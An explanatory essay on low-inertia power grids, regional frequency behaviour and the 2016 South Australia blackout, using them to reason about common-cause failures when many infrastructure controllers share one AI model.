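# What low-inertia power grids can teach about many infrastructure controllers sharing one AI model

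## Grid inertia, frequency and the question about shared AI models

Grid inertia is the energy stored in the spinning machinery of a power grid, mostly in the generators of coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants. When supply and demand fall out of balance, inertia slows the change in the grid's frequency, which gives other equipment a few seconds to correct the imbalance. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines add little or no inertia. Grids once had so much of it that operators did not monitor it, but several operators now enforce a minimum. In a newer arrangement, many separate controllers (devices or programs that measure a system and act on it) run on one AI model or on close copies of it. The question is whether experience with low-inertia grids helps explain how such controllers might fail together.

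### Why the frequency moves

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generators have to match what customers draw at every moment. Any mismatch changes how fast the generators turn. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide for non-specialists from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, compares the generators to machines joined by chains. Electromagnetic forces hold them in step, and their common speed sets the frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The frequency is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. It falls as the machines slow down when customers draw more than the plants supply, and rises when the plants supply too much.

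Their worked example has 30 identical plants of 1,000 megawatts (MW) meeting a demand of 30,000 MW. One plant fails, and demand stays the same. The other 29 burn no more fuel, but for the moment they supply the missing 1,000 MW, about 34 MW each, from the energy stored in their spinning generators. Each generator stores about 4 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), enough to run at full power for four seconds, and the 29 together store about 115 GW·s. One second after the failure, the frequency has fallen to roughly 59.7 Hz. Without correction, it would fall past 59.5 Hz after about two seconds, the point at which circuit breakers in most of the United States start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid.

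Governors normally prevent this. A governor is a control on a power plant that opens a steam or water valve when the frequency drops, but the valve takes time to open. In the example, the plants' output begins to rise after a little over half a second and takes about three seconds to stop the frequency's fall, at just above 59.6 Hz. Demand also helps a little, since many motors draw less power when they turn more slowly. No customer loses power in this case, but with much less inertia the same governors would have acted too late.

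### The swing equation

The calculation behind these figures takes two steps. A spinning mass holds energy in proportion to the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in frequency costs about 2% of the stored energy. And the machines lose energy at a rate equal to the power that has gone missing. Together these give

RoCoF = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × E)

RoCoF is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second. ΔP is the power lost, in gigawatts; f₀ is the nominal frequency, 50 or 60 Hz; and E is the kinetic energy, in gigawatt-seconds, of all the machines still connected. Frequency falls when supply is lost. If a 60 Hz grid with 115 GW·s of kinetic energy loses 1 GW of supply, its frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second, as in the example.

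Engineers call this relation the swing equation. *Impact of Low Rotational Inertia on Power System Stability and Operation* (Ulbig, Borsche and Andersson, 2013) uses a fuller version that adds a term for how demand changes with frequency. The short version describes the first moments after a fault, before governors and motors have any effect.

E depends on which machines are running and hardly on how much power they produce. A plant adds the same inertia at 60% of its output as at full output, and none once it disconnects. Ulbig and colleagues estimated Germany's inertia during 2012. They expressed it as how many seconds a machine could deliver its rated power from stored energy alone, and assumed six seconds for conventional plants and zero for wind and solar. The national figure dropped to between three and four seconds when wind and solar supplied a large share of the power. It was below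 four seconds for 293 hours of the year and reached its minimum over Christmas, when demand was low and the wind unusually strong.

### What inverters do instead

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current for the grid. Wind turbines have heavy rotating parts, but modern ones generally feed the grid through power electronics too, so the grid's frequency does not set their speed. An inverter has no rotating mass, so any response to a falling frequency comes from its program.

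CIGRE's *Impact of high penetration of inverter-based generation on system inertia of networks*, a summary from an international association of grid engineers, distinguishes two ways an inverter can respond when grid frequency falls. In fast frequency response, the inverter adds power after it measures the fall. Because measuring takes time, this can reduce the average rate of change over, say, half a second, but not the initial peak. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage and frequency instead of copying the grid's, and it delivers extra power almost at once when supply falls short. CIGRE would reserve the term "virtual inertia" for this second kind of response. It requires stored energy, and the inverter may have to suspend it during a fault because the electronics can carry only limited current.

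A grid can have low inertia without being fragile. Denholm and colleagues point out that inverters remove inertia but, when suitably programmed, also reduce the need for it, because electronics can act many times faster than valves. For years, Texas has paid some industrial customers to disconnect within about half a second when the frequency falls below 59.7 Hz. Denholm and colleagues conclude in their guide that declining inertia is not a significant barrier to adding much more wind and solar power in most of the United States.

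*A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) instead treats inertia as a form of slack, and a grid with little of it as tightly coupled, with less time to correct mistakes. Both accounts can be right, because a grid with less slack can run well if its automatic responses are quick and correct. But an inverter's response is a setting that can be misconfigured, unlike the inertia of a spinning generator, and many inverters can have the same setting.

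### One grid, several frequencies

So far the grid has had a single frequency. In the first seconds after a fault it can have several, and engineers then work with an average, the centre-of-inertia frequency, in which each region counts in proportion to its stored energy:

f(COI) = (E₁f₁ + E₂f₂ + … + Eₙfₙ) / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

Here f₁ is the frequency in the first region, E₁ is the energy stored in that region's machines, and so on for all n regions. Suppose a region with 90% of the inertia is at 50.0 Hz and one with the other 10% is at 49.4 Hz. The average is 49.94 Hz, only 0.06 Hz below the normal 50 Hz, but the second region is 0.6 Hz below it. Ulbig and colleagues warn that deviations of more than half a hertz can cause a good deal of generation to trip, that is, to disconnect automatically because a measured value has crossed a limit.

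*Conditions for Regional Frequency Stability in Power System Scheduling* (Badesa, Teng and Strbac, 2020) showed that after a fault, the frequency in any region equals the centre-of-inertia frequency plus oscillations between the regions. The paper simulated Great Britain as two regions, with 90% of the inertia in England and 10% in Scotland. After a loss of 1.8 GW in England, the frequencies in both regions roughly followed the centre-of-inertia frequency. But after a loss of only 0.6 GW in Scotland, the Scottish frequency fell extremely fast for the first few seconds.

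This is because, in their equations, extra power flows north only as the two regions drift out of step, so at the first instant Scotland's own machines must make up the whole loss. Because they have a tenth of the total inertia, they start to slow ten times as fast as the average. The Scottish loss is a third the size of the English one and moves the average a third as fast, but the frequency in Scotland begins to fall three times as fast as the frequency in England did after the larger loss. An operator watching only the average would wrongly rank the English loss as more severe.

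A weak connection between regions can also make a region's frequency differ from the grid average. In another pair of simulations, England and Scotland had equal inertia, and a weak connection between them was enough to push the regional frequency past Britain's limit of 0.8 Hz below normal, although the average was about the same as with a strong connection. Records from California between 2013 and 2024 make it possible to measure how wide this gap becomes on a real grid.

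Operators often set inertia policy by the total for the whole grid. In 2025, Great Britain's system operator, NESO, recommended lowering the minimum from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (equivalent here to gigawatt-seconds), having found no material increase in risk for the coming year. By the swing equation, a loss of 1.8 GW would then change the frequency by 0.44 Hz per second instead of 0.38, a modest difference, but these figures are averages across the grid. *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025: independent review*, prepared for the energy regulator Ofgem, found the general approach sound but noted that NESO's analysis used a simplified frequency model and lacked detailed validation. In continental Europe, the association of transmission operators, ENTSO-E (2025), has proposed a method for calculating how much inertia the grid will need in the long term.

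### A hundred controllers

The comparison with AI combines two claims, that an average can hide a local danger and that similar equipment can fail together. Neither implies the other. A region with varied equipment can have too little inertia, and a grid with plenty of inertia can have a thousand inverters with the same faulty setting. The comparison, which applies both claims to shared AI models, is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

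The second claim carries over more easily. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how the British finance sector builds many services on a handful of outside models. If one of those models fails, every firm that relies on it is affected at the same time, and no firm can see the shared dependence by itself. The same concern would apply to power grids as operators bring AI into their control rooms.

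Suppose that 100 controllers each fail in 1% of situations. Their failures could be independent, or the controllers could be identical and all face the same situation, so that they all fail at the same time.

| | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per situation | 1 | 1 |
| Situations with no failure | about 37% | 99% |
| Situations with ten or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
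| Situations in which all 100 fail | practically never | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in both columns, and so is the record of any single controller, so testing controllers one at a time would not reveal the difference between the groups. Day-to-day experience might even make the identical group look safer, because it runs without a fault in 99 situations out of 100, while the independent group has at least one fault in 63.

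Still, a decent argument for sharing is that the shared model may be better. If it failed in 0.1% of situations, and a mixture of weaker models failed independently in 1%, sharing would cut the average number of failures tenfold. But all 100 controllers would fail together once in a thousand situations, which is thousands of times more often than ten of the independent controllers would. The shared model is therefore preferable if the system can survive 100 failures at once, but may not be if it can survive only about ten.

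The identical column also makes the strong assumption that every controller faces the same situation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which concerns groups of AI agents built on large language models, warns that agents with a common base model can fail simultaneously "on the same inputs". Two controllers in different cities may share a model but receive different sensor readings, and so go wrong on different days. Different models may also make some of the same mistakes. Real groups of controllers fall between the two columns, and where they fall has to be measured.

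### Failing together and failing in sequence

In a common-cause failure, several components fail from one shared cause. In a cascade, one component's failure overloads or disturbs the next. The two can look alike from outside, because both can take down a great deal of equipment within seconds. Saving the first component would save the others in a cascade, but not in a common-cause failure, where they all have the same flaw already. Varied equipment protects against a common cause, while spare capacity or the ability to isolate a fault protects against a cascade.

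*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* similarly distinguishes faults caused by building AI agents on the same model from errors that spread because the agents influence one another. A hundred controllers failing at once is therefore not evidence of a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of far larger disasters, sets a similar requirement that anyone who proposes a route from an AI failure to a catastrophe explain how the effects would spread or accumulate.

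For a power grid, the swing equation provides the first step of such an explanation. Suppose that 100 solar and battery plants on the earlier grid, which has 115 GW·s of stored energy, have AI controllers, and that each plant delivers 50 MW. If one controller shuts down its plant, the frequency falls at 0.013 Hz per second, and the governors can easily correct the drop. If all 100 controllers run on the same model and shut down their plants in response to the same input, ΔP is 5 GW and the frequency falls at 1.3 Hz per second. It reaches 59.5 Hz in about 0.4 seconds, before the governors have begun to raise output.

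Up to that point the failure is purely common-cause. But the utilities CIGRE surveyed capped the rate of change of frequency at 0.125, 0.5, 1 or 3 Hz per second, and 1.3 Hz per second exceeds all but the last of these limits. Protective relays set to the lower limits could now disconnect further plants that use no AI, and each loss would add to ΔP.

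## California 2013 to 2024: local frequency changes that the average understates

A protective relay reacts to the frequency at its own location, which can differ from the grid average. *Understanding Regional Inertia Dynamics in CAISO from Real Grid Disturbances* (Dulal, Olama and colleagues, 2025) found that during seven sudden losses of generation in California between 2013 and 2024, the frequency in the state initially fell two to six times as fast as the frequency of the whole grid. The paper attributes this largely to solar power and low inertia. The gap is real, but its cause is harder to establish from seven events.

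### The recorders and the seven events

California belongs to the Western Interconnection, a single synchronised grid covering 14 US states, two Canadian provinces and the north of Baja California in Mexico. The University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory collect readings from frequency recorders across the country, which use GPS time so that readings from distant places can be aligned. The researchers took the size of each loss from figures confirmed by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

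The researchers averaged the Californian recorders with equal weights because they had no data on how inertia was distributed within the state. They took the start of each event as the moment when the slope of the frequency changed most, then moved a 0.1-second window across the first half second and kept the steepest slope. For the whole grid they used the median of all recorders, and for the "local" figure they used an individual recorder. They inferred the stored energy by putting each slope and the power lost into the swing equation.

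| Start (local time) | Power lost (MW) | Whole grid (mHz/s) | California (mHz/s) | One recorder (mHz/s) | Inferred energy, whole grid (GW·s) | Inferred energy, California (GW·s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2013, 9:49 | 1,130 | 42 | 207 | 307 | 815 | 164 |
| 2 Feb 2014, 12:29 | 1,450 | 58 | 261 | 435 | 502 | 167 |
| 9 Oct 2017, 12:14 | 973 | 104 | 422 | 1,139 | 280 | 69 |
| 1 Dec 2018, 11:06 | 1,114 | 39 | 227 | 383 | 860 | 147 |
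| 15 Oct 2021, 17:49 | 988 | 34 | 114 | 178 | 864 | 261 |
| 6 April 2022, 15:05 | 794 | 44 | 157 | 335 | 536 | 152 |
| 31 Aug 2024, 0:36 | 771 | 27 | 65 | 133 | 855 | 356 |

In December 2018, frequency changed at 39 millihertz (thousandths of a hertz) per second across the whole grid, 227 in California and 383 at a single recorder. The grid-wide rate was about a sixth of the Californian rate and a tenth of the rate at the recorder. The gap was smallest in August 2024, at 65 millihertz per second against 27 grid-wide.

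The gap also closed quickly. In five of the seven events, the frequency elsewhere began to fall about 0.2 seconds after California's. The delay was 0.1 seconds in 2022, and in 2021 the method detected none. Machines in other states slow down because they are releasing energy to replace what California has lost, so the delay indicates how soon that energy arrives. Dulal and colleagues interpret the short delays as a sign that California is strongly connected to its neighbours.

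### A grid of two regions

A made-up grid with two regions is enough to produce a gap like this. The north stores 400 GW·s (400,000 megawatt-seconds) and the south 100 GW·s. The grid runs at 60 Hz, and the south loses 1,000 MW. The swing equation then gives two rates of fall:

Whole grid: (1 × 60) / (2 × 500) = 0.06 Hz per second

South, at first: (1 × 60) / (2 × 100) = 0.30 Hz per second

The north has not begun to slow at this point. Weighting each region by its stored energy gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the average correctly describes how fast the grid as a whole is losing energy. But because the south has only a fifth of the inertia, it gets only a fifth of the weight in the average, and its frequency falls five times as fast as the average.

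A company that publishes one failure rate for all its AI controllers could similarly hide a day of many failures in a small city, because a city with few controllers has little weight in the average. On a grid, low inertia both reduces a region's weight in the average and makes its frequency fall faster, so the average is least informative about the region whose frequency changes most. Having few AI controllers, however, does not make each one more likely to fail.

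The equations that Badesa and colleagues use for two regions also give the next second or so. Leaving out governors and any damping, and supposing that one full swing between the regions takes two seconds, the example develops like this:

| Time after the loss | South | North | Average | Extra power flowing south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | falls at 0.30 Hz/s | steady | falls at 0.06 Hz/s | 0 MW |
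| 0.5 s | falls at 0.06 Hz/s | falls at 0.06 Hz/s | falls at 0.06 Hz/s | 800 MW |
| 1 s | rises at 0.18 Hz/s | falls at 0.12 Hz/s | falls at 0.06 Hz/s | 1,600 MW |

After half a second the south is at about 59.89 Hz and the average is at 59.97 Hz. Both are far above the 59.5 Hz at which customers start to lose power. The early danger is therefore mainly to equipment that trips on the rate of change rather than on low frequency. The lines between the regions are under more strain, because the swing overshoots and they must briefly carry an extra 1,600 MW to cover a loss of 1,000 MW.

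The measured rate of change also depends on the length of the measurement window. The southern frequency falls at an average of 0.30 Hz per second over the first 0.1 seconds, but only 0.21 Hz per second over the first half second. AEMO, Australia's electricity market operator, uses a half-second period in its *Inertia Requirements Methodology* to calculate how much inertia it needs. The Californian peaks come from 0.1-second windows, so a relay with a half-second window would probably have registered lower values.

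### What the seven events cannot separate

Dulal and colleagues included only losses that began inside California, so California's frequency may have fallen faster because the state had little inertia, because the lost power was there, or both. In the two-region example, if the north loses the 1,000 MW, its frequency falls at 0.075 Hz per second, a quarter faster than the average, even though the north has four fifths of the inertia. Frequency in any region smaller than the whole grid will fall faster than the average when the loss is inside that region, and in a small region it would do so by a wide margin even if the region were full of coal plants.

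The earliest event supports this. In July 2013, before the growth in solar power that Dulal and colleagues date from 2014, California's frequency already fell 4.9 times as fast as the whole grid's. The ratio was 5.8 in December 2018, so most of the gap already existed in 2013. A better test would examine California's response to losses in other states, or compare losses of the same size in regions with different amounts of inertia.

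The inertia figures cannot settle the question, because Dulal and colleagues calculated them from the rates of change. For a given loss of power, a faster fall in frequency always gives a lower inertia estimate. California's share of the grid's inertia has the same problem. The power lost cancels out, so the share is just the grid-wide rate divided by the Californian rate, which for December 2018 is 39/227, or 17%. The 2014 figure for the whole grid's inertia does not follow from the formula. A loss of 1,450 MW and a rate of 58 mHz/s imply about 750 GW·s, not 502, which would lower California's share from 33% to 22%.

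A larger oddity is that the estimates for the whole grid triple from 280 GW·s in October 2017 to 860 GW·s in December 2018. A threefold change in fourteen months is hard to believe, even though different plants run at different hours and seasons. The 2017 event was unusual because it began with a wildfire near transmission lines, after which many solar plants cut their output. A short circuit on a line can shift the voltage wave abruptly, and a recorder may register this as a very fast change of frequency, especially when measuring over a tenth of a second. It seems unwise to rely heavily on that day's figure of 1,139 mHz/s.

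In *Frequency Performance and Regional Inertia Analysis in High IBR Penetration Systems*, Zhang, Mitra and colleagues provide an independent figure for the same grid. Their planning model of the Western Interconnection stores 245 GW·s on a day with a good deal of wind and solar power, while the other six estimates from California range from 502 to 864 GW·s. The model's roughly 109 GW of conventional output would store about 440 GW·s at four seconds per unit of output, the ratio in the 30-plant example from Denholm and colleagues. Because the estimates differ this much, the measured frequencies deserve more trust than the inertia inferred from them.

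Using a median adds a smaller problem. Unlike a centre-of-inertia average, a median mostly reflects the area with the most recorders. If most recorders are outside California, California's early fall barely affects the median, and the reported gap is wider than the gap from the true average. Noise may widen the reported gap further, because the steepest of several short slopes tends to be an overestimate, especially for one recorder compared with a median of many.

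#### Did batteries bring the inertia back?

Dulal and colleagues also report that inertia recovered after 2018 and credit batteries. California's large-battery capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2018 to 13 GW in 2024, and some inverters there can now respond to a fall in frequency almost immediately. But the events also occurred at different times of day. All four events up to 2018 began between 9:49 and 12:29, when solar output is usually high and fewer conventional plants run. The three later events began at 15:05, 17:49 and 0:36.

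The highest regional figure, 356 GW·s, comes from half an hour after midnight, when there was no solar power to displace conventional plants. The only later event with the sun still high, in April 2022, gives 152 GW·s, which is below the 2013 figure and almost the same as the December 2018 one. Batteries may well have helped, but this is the only reasonably fair comparison in the record, and it shows little sign that they did.

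Most batteries may also not act fast enough to count. Zhang and colleagues write that although many inverters in the United States can provide frequency response, they do not widely do so because their owners have little incentive. In their simulations, batteries substantially raised the lowest frequency but were less effective than spinning machines at limiting the initial rate of change. Energy-Storage.news' *AEMO sets grid-forming BESS as a priority action for 2026* reports that the Australian operator is still investigating how far batteries' synthetic inertia can replace physical inertia.

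Measuring inertia without waiting for a fault avoids the circularity. *Inertia Measurements in the GB Power System*, by Berry, Enas and colleagues, describes equipment that pushes a small repeating power signal into the grid while sensors pick up the resulting changes in frequency, typically 1 to 20 mHz. For mainland Britain, a bank of ultracapacitors supplies a signal of 10 MW peak to peak. The paper also reports a three-week trial on a small island that a cable fault had cut off from the mainland. Inertia there ranged from 25 to 80 MW·s during the day and from 25 to 40 MW·s at night. Inertia varies less on a big grid, where no single machine matters as much, but the island's results are still a reason to be wary of inferring a ten-year trend from seven moments.

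### Where a loss does the most damage

Simulations can test the same fault in different places, which the Californian record does not allow. *Disturbance propagation, inertia location and slow modes* (Pagnier and Jacquod, 2018) models the continental European grid with 3,809 nodes and 4,944 lines, and simulates the loss of 900 MW at different points. When the loss was in Greece, frequencies over large areas changed at up to 0.5 Hz per second. The same loss in Switzerland never produced a rate above 0.1 Hz per second, and the disturbance died out within a few hundred kilometres.

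Inertia explains only part of this. In the model, Spain and eastern Europe have less inertia than the strip from Belgium to northern Italy, and the inertia near the fault largely determines the response in the first one or two seconds. But when Pagnier and Jacquod halved the inertia in France, a loss in Greece disturbed eastern France no more than before. When they doubled it in the Balkans, the first shock was weaker, but the frequency there was still changing fairly fast after two seconds.

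The shape of the network explains the rest. A grid swings in natural patterns called modes, which engineers can calculate from how strongly its lines connect each place to the others. In the slowest mode of the European grid, the Iberian peninsula and the Balkans move a great deal and the middle hardly moves, like the ends and pivot of a seesaw. If uᵢ is how much a mode moves place i, in a simplified version of the model with the same inertia everywhere, a loss at place b disturbs place i through that mode in proportion to uᵢ × u_b. A loss in Greece therefore excites the slow mode strongly, and Spain swings while eastern France, in between, moves fairly little. A loss in Switzerland, where u is close to zero, barely excites this mode.

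Added inertia therefore helps much less in some places than in others. Pagnier and Jacquod summed the rates of frequency change over the whole grid for five seconds after a loss. Adding 30% more inertia, mostly in places that the slow modes hardly move, lowered this sum by less than 10%. Adding the same amount in the places those modes move most lowered it by more than 30%. Moving inertia towards those places could even make the grid more resilient with less inertia in total. An operator that sets a minimum only for total inertia would count that change as a loss of security.

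Zhang and colleagues simulated the same grid that Dulal and colleagues measured, and found weak spots in it. The usual worst case for the Western Interconnection is the loss of two large units in the south, totaling 2,750 MW. In the simulations, this made the frequency near the fault change at 607 mHz/s. But losing only 420 MW in a thinly supplied area in the middle of the US part of the grid produced a rate of 920 mHz/s. The high-voltage backbone goes around this area, and few large machines run there. Planners who study only the largest possible loss could easily miss this weak spot.

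How far the frequency falls in one place depends on more than its distance from the fault. After the 2,750 MW loss in the south, the lowest frequency on the simulated grid occurred thousands of miles away in Alberta, where the connection is weak and there are few large machines. Zhang and colleagues then replaced conventional plants until inverters supplied 69.6% of the power, and assumed that none of the inverters supported the frequency. Near the fault, the frequency fell to a minimum of 59.508 Hz, just above the level at which customers are disconnected, but in parts of Alberta it fell below that level.

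Inverter settings made a large difference in that case. When eleven batteries in Arizona responded with their default settings, the margin near the fault grew from 8 to 21 mHz. With settings tuned to each site, the same batteries raised it to 100 mHz. So a weak region does not always need more spinning mass, but it then depends on how its inverters are configured.

*Effects of inertia distribution on regional frequency heterogeneity* (2024), a paper from the University of Manchester, reports that how much one region's frequency differed from the rest depended on the ratio of the inertia in the disturbed region to the inertia elsewhere, not on either region's inertia alone or on the total. Low inertia in a region is therefore not enough to make its frequency diverge from the average. The two-region example behaves the same way at the first instant. If both regions double their inertia, the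 frequency in the south falls at 0.15 Hz per second and the average at 0.03, half as fast as before, but the south still falls five times as fast as the average.

So the ratio affects how misleading the average is, but how fast frequency changes across the grid also depends on the total. A relay set to trip at 0.2 Hz per second would trip in the original but not in the doubled version, although the ratio is five in both. California's ratio of five or six to one is therefore not enough to tell whether the state's equipment was in any danger. Dulal and colleagues mention the Iberian blackout of April 2025 as a warning, but none of their seven events led to a general blackout. Zhang and colleagues do not regard the regional gaps as an immediate concern in the western United States, since relays that trip on the rate of change are rare there.

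### Turning regional theory into limits

Where such relays are common, or where a region may have to run alone, an operator needs a limit for each region. Badesa and colleagues derived one by adding the largest possible swing to the average:

average rate + (A × ω) ≤ permitted rate

A is the size of the region's swing in hertz, and ω is how fast it swings, in radians per second. In the two-region example, the average rate is 0.06 Hz per second and A × ω for the south is 0.24, which add up to the south's initial rate of 0.30. If the permitted rate were 0.2, the south would exceed it even though the grid's average would not.

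No general algebraic formula gives A and ω for three or more regions, so Badesa and colleagues simulate many operating conditions and fit a linear approximation to the results. They also ignore that swings fade, which makes the limit cautious. A cautious limit costs money because operators may run plants, or pay for other services, that the grid doesn't need.

Liu, Wang and Bi (2025), in *RoCoF Constrained Regional Inertia Security Region*, compared several ways of drawing the boundary between safe and unsafe amounts of inertia in a three-region model, and checked them against detailed simulation. A limit based on the average frequency change misplaced the boundary by about 56%, on the unsafe side. A cautious method of the kind Badesa and colleagues use was off by 24%, and the paper's own method by about 1%. In a four-hour test schedule, running the grid cost $94,000 with the average-based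 limit, $154,000 with the paper's regional limit and $191,000 with the cautious one. These figures come from a small test grid, but they suggest why an operator might be slow to give up the average.

They also found that adding inertia to a region can make that region's own frequency change faster. Roughly tripling one region's inertia brought its peak rate of change down to the permitted 0.8 Hz per second. Increasing the inertia by almost half again pushed the peak back up, because two swings that had been out of step now peaked closer together. Under some settings, the fastest change came between 2 and 2.5 seconds after the disturbance. A study that covers only the first half second, as the Californian one does, would miss such a peak.

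Pinheiro, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Framework for Assessing Effective Regional Inertia*, reached a similar result by a different method. They added a spinning machine to one node of a small test grid. The frequency at that node became easier to disturb unless the machine's inertia constant exceeded four seconds. Because the new machine is so close, it takes over much of the immediate response from the larger generators farther away, and a light machine slows down quickly. Adding up the inertia inside a region's borders would miss this effect.

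Australia has gone further than most in writing this into rules. AEMO's *2024 Inertia Report* states that inertia "is not a purely global quantity" and sets two inertia levels for each mainland region. The first applies when a region has separated from the rest of the grid or might do so. The second, new in 2024, applies while the regions are connected and is the region's share of a minimum for the whole mainland.

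| Region | Needed to run securely alone (GW·s) | Part of the connected minimum (GW·s) |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| Queensland | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| South Australia | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Victoria | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Mainland total | 47.2 | 36.2 |
| Tasmania | 3.8 | none |

To find the connected minimum, AEMO simulated the most serious credible loss in each region and varied the inertia until the grid only just passed. By sharing inertia, the four regions need about 11 GW·s less in total than they would if each stood alone. But AEMO still divides the total among the regions, partly so that none is left far short if its connections fail. This is a practical concern in South Australia, which separated from the rest of the grid eight times between 2015 and 2022. Tasmania, which is connected to the mainland only by a direct-current cable, has to meet its own level.

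The levels also depend on how much fast response each region has. South Australia's 5.6 GW·s is based on having 315 MW of equipment that can respond within a second, much of it probably batteries. With less of that equipment, the state would need more inertia.

The network companies must have the inertia available continuously from December 2027, and several may not be ready. In 2024 AEMO found no shortfall in New South Wales, but its *2025 Transition Plan for System Security* (2025) forecast deficits there and in Victoria from 2027–28, with further needs in Queensland and Tasmania but none in South Australia. The main remedy is the synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine that burns no fuel, fitted with a flywheel to store more energy. These can take five years or more to approve, buy and install, so the companies may have to pay existing plants to provide inertia in the meantime.

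AEMC (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's energy rule-maker, kept the December 2027 date. The rule-maker had considered buying inertia in a real-time market instead, but AEMC (2025) did not expect conditions in which such a market would benefit consumers. A significant rise in the minimum levels could change that, as could more operating limits tied to the rate of change of frequency.

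## Two blackouts compared: South Australia 2016, Spain and Portugal 2025

On 28 September 2016 all of South Australia lost power, and on 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal did. Both grids had a lot of wind or solar power at the time, and in both the frequency collapsed at the end, so low inertia was an obvious possible cause. In South Australia, a hidden setting in the wind turbines started the failure, and low inertia explains part of what followed. In Spain and Portugal, the main problem was poor voltage control, and more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe.

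### South Australia: a limit missing from the models

Just before the blackout, South Australia was using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW, five gas-fired units 330 MW, and two connections to the neighbouring state of Victoria the remaining 613 MW. Most of the imports came through the Heywood Interconnector, a pair of alternating-current lines. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) describes the next minute and a half.

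Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h brought down three high-voltage lines. A short circuit on a line pulls the voltage down over a wide area until circuit breakers disconnect the line. Here the breakers took about a tenth of a second each time. Five faults in 87 seconds caused six dips in voltage, because one line automatically reconnected while it was still damaged. At Davenport, a substation in the north of the state, the voltage fell to 40% of normal in the last four dips.

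Wind turbines are supposed to ride through such dips. When the voltage at a turbine falls below a threshold, set in South Australia at 80% to 90% of normal, its software suspends normal operation, keeps the turbine connected and then restores its output. Each dip that day was mild enough for the turbines to ride through. But many turbines also counted the dips, and disconnected, stopped or cut their output if the count exceeded a preset limit within two minutes. The limit protected the tower and drive train from repeated strain and gave certain resistors time to cool.

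The limit varied from one wind farm to another, and so did the losses that AEMO recorded.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Dips counted | Output lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 198 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 194 |
| Mt Millar | no limit | 5 | 65 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 26, briefly |
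| Canunda, Lake Bonney 1, 2 and 3 | 10 (one unconfirmed) | 0 or 1 | 16, briefly |

The first five farms began to shut down at 16:18:08, when their turbines registered a third dip, and the grid withstood the loss. At 16:18:15 the three farms with a limit of five dips shut down after the sixth. Mt Millar dropped out at the same time because its turbines supply no power during a dip and recover slowly afterwards. The nine farms' output fell by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. About 35 MW of that came from turbines that shut down because of high wind.

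Waterloo is the most useful case because it kept running after counting six dips, twice as many as the first five farms counted. Its limit was ten. A few turbines in the first group also kept running, because only two of the dips were deep enough at their location to count. Turbines with identical settings therefore behaved differently when they received different inputs, and controllers that share an AI model can do the same.

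AEMO did not know that the limit existed. It had prepared for a sudden loss of about 260 MW, the output of the Lake Bonney wind farms, which depend on a single line. It had not prepared to lose several wind farms at once because they shared a setting.

The usual checks would not have revealed the limit either. The simulation models the wind farms had submitted left it out, and nobody had reported such a shutdown to AEMO after earlier faults. Engineers rarely short-circuit a working grid to test a wind farm, because this could damage equipment or cut off customers. In Europe they test single turbines in isolation, but as far as AEMO knew, no such test had used six voltage dips in two minutes.

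AGL, an energy company with wind farms in the state, replied that its plant had performed as designed and complied with the generator performance standards and its licences, and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three of the faults. AEMO's findings partly support the claim of compliance, since the national standards contained no specific requirement that would have prevented the shutdowns. But AGL's statement does not settle whether every wind farm followed the rules, because AER, the Australian energy regulator, separately investigated the events just before the blackout, and some of the issues went to court.

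The owners soon found they could raise the limits without harming the turbines. The first group's limit rose from two dips in two minutes to at least six, and the second's from five to twenty. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the state's grid within two seconds, and every running wind farm in the first group stayed connected. AEMO thinks some or all of their turbines would probably have shut down under the old limit. Raising the limits achieved this without making them more varied.

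AEMO also proposed a new procedure for what it called "type" risk. Many small, mass-produced generators at different sites can be the same model, so one flaw could trip them all at once. AEMO suggested the procedure might resemble how the aircraft industry handles a fault in one type of aircraft.

### What low inertia added

When the wind farms cut their output, power from Victoria replaced it, and the flow through Heywood rose from about 510 MW to 890 MW. An alternating-current line carries more power as the angle between the voltage waves at its two ends widens, up to 90 degrees. Beyond that, it carries less, and the two grids fall out of step. The angle between South Australia and Victoria passed 90 degrees, and the voltage dropped across the whole state. At 16:18:15.8 a relay opened both lines, as designed, to protect the equipment.

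South Australia had now lost the 510 MW that it normally drew through Heywood and the 456 MW from the wind farms, 966 MW in all. The spinning generators still connected stored only 3 GW·s. The swing equation gives

RoCoF = (0.966 × 50) / (2 × 3) ≈ 8 Hz per second

AEMO put the actual rate at about 6 Hz per second. The short formula does not account for any fall in demand, and AEMO cautioned that frequency readings may be inaccurate when the voltage angle jumps as sharply as it did here. By either figure, frequency changed far faster than the 1.3 Hz per second in the earlier example with 100 AI controllers.

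The last defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers in stages as the frequency falls from 49 to 47.5 Hz. At 6 Hz per second, the frequency passes through that range in a quarter of a second. The relays and circuit breakers need 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to act, so most of the blocks would have disconnected too late. Half a second after the separation, the frequency was below 47 Hz and the three largest gas-fired units shut down. In AEMO's simulations, load shedding reliably stopped the fall at rates up to 3 Hz per second, but very rarely stopped it at rates above 4 Hz per second.

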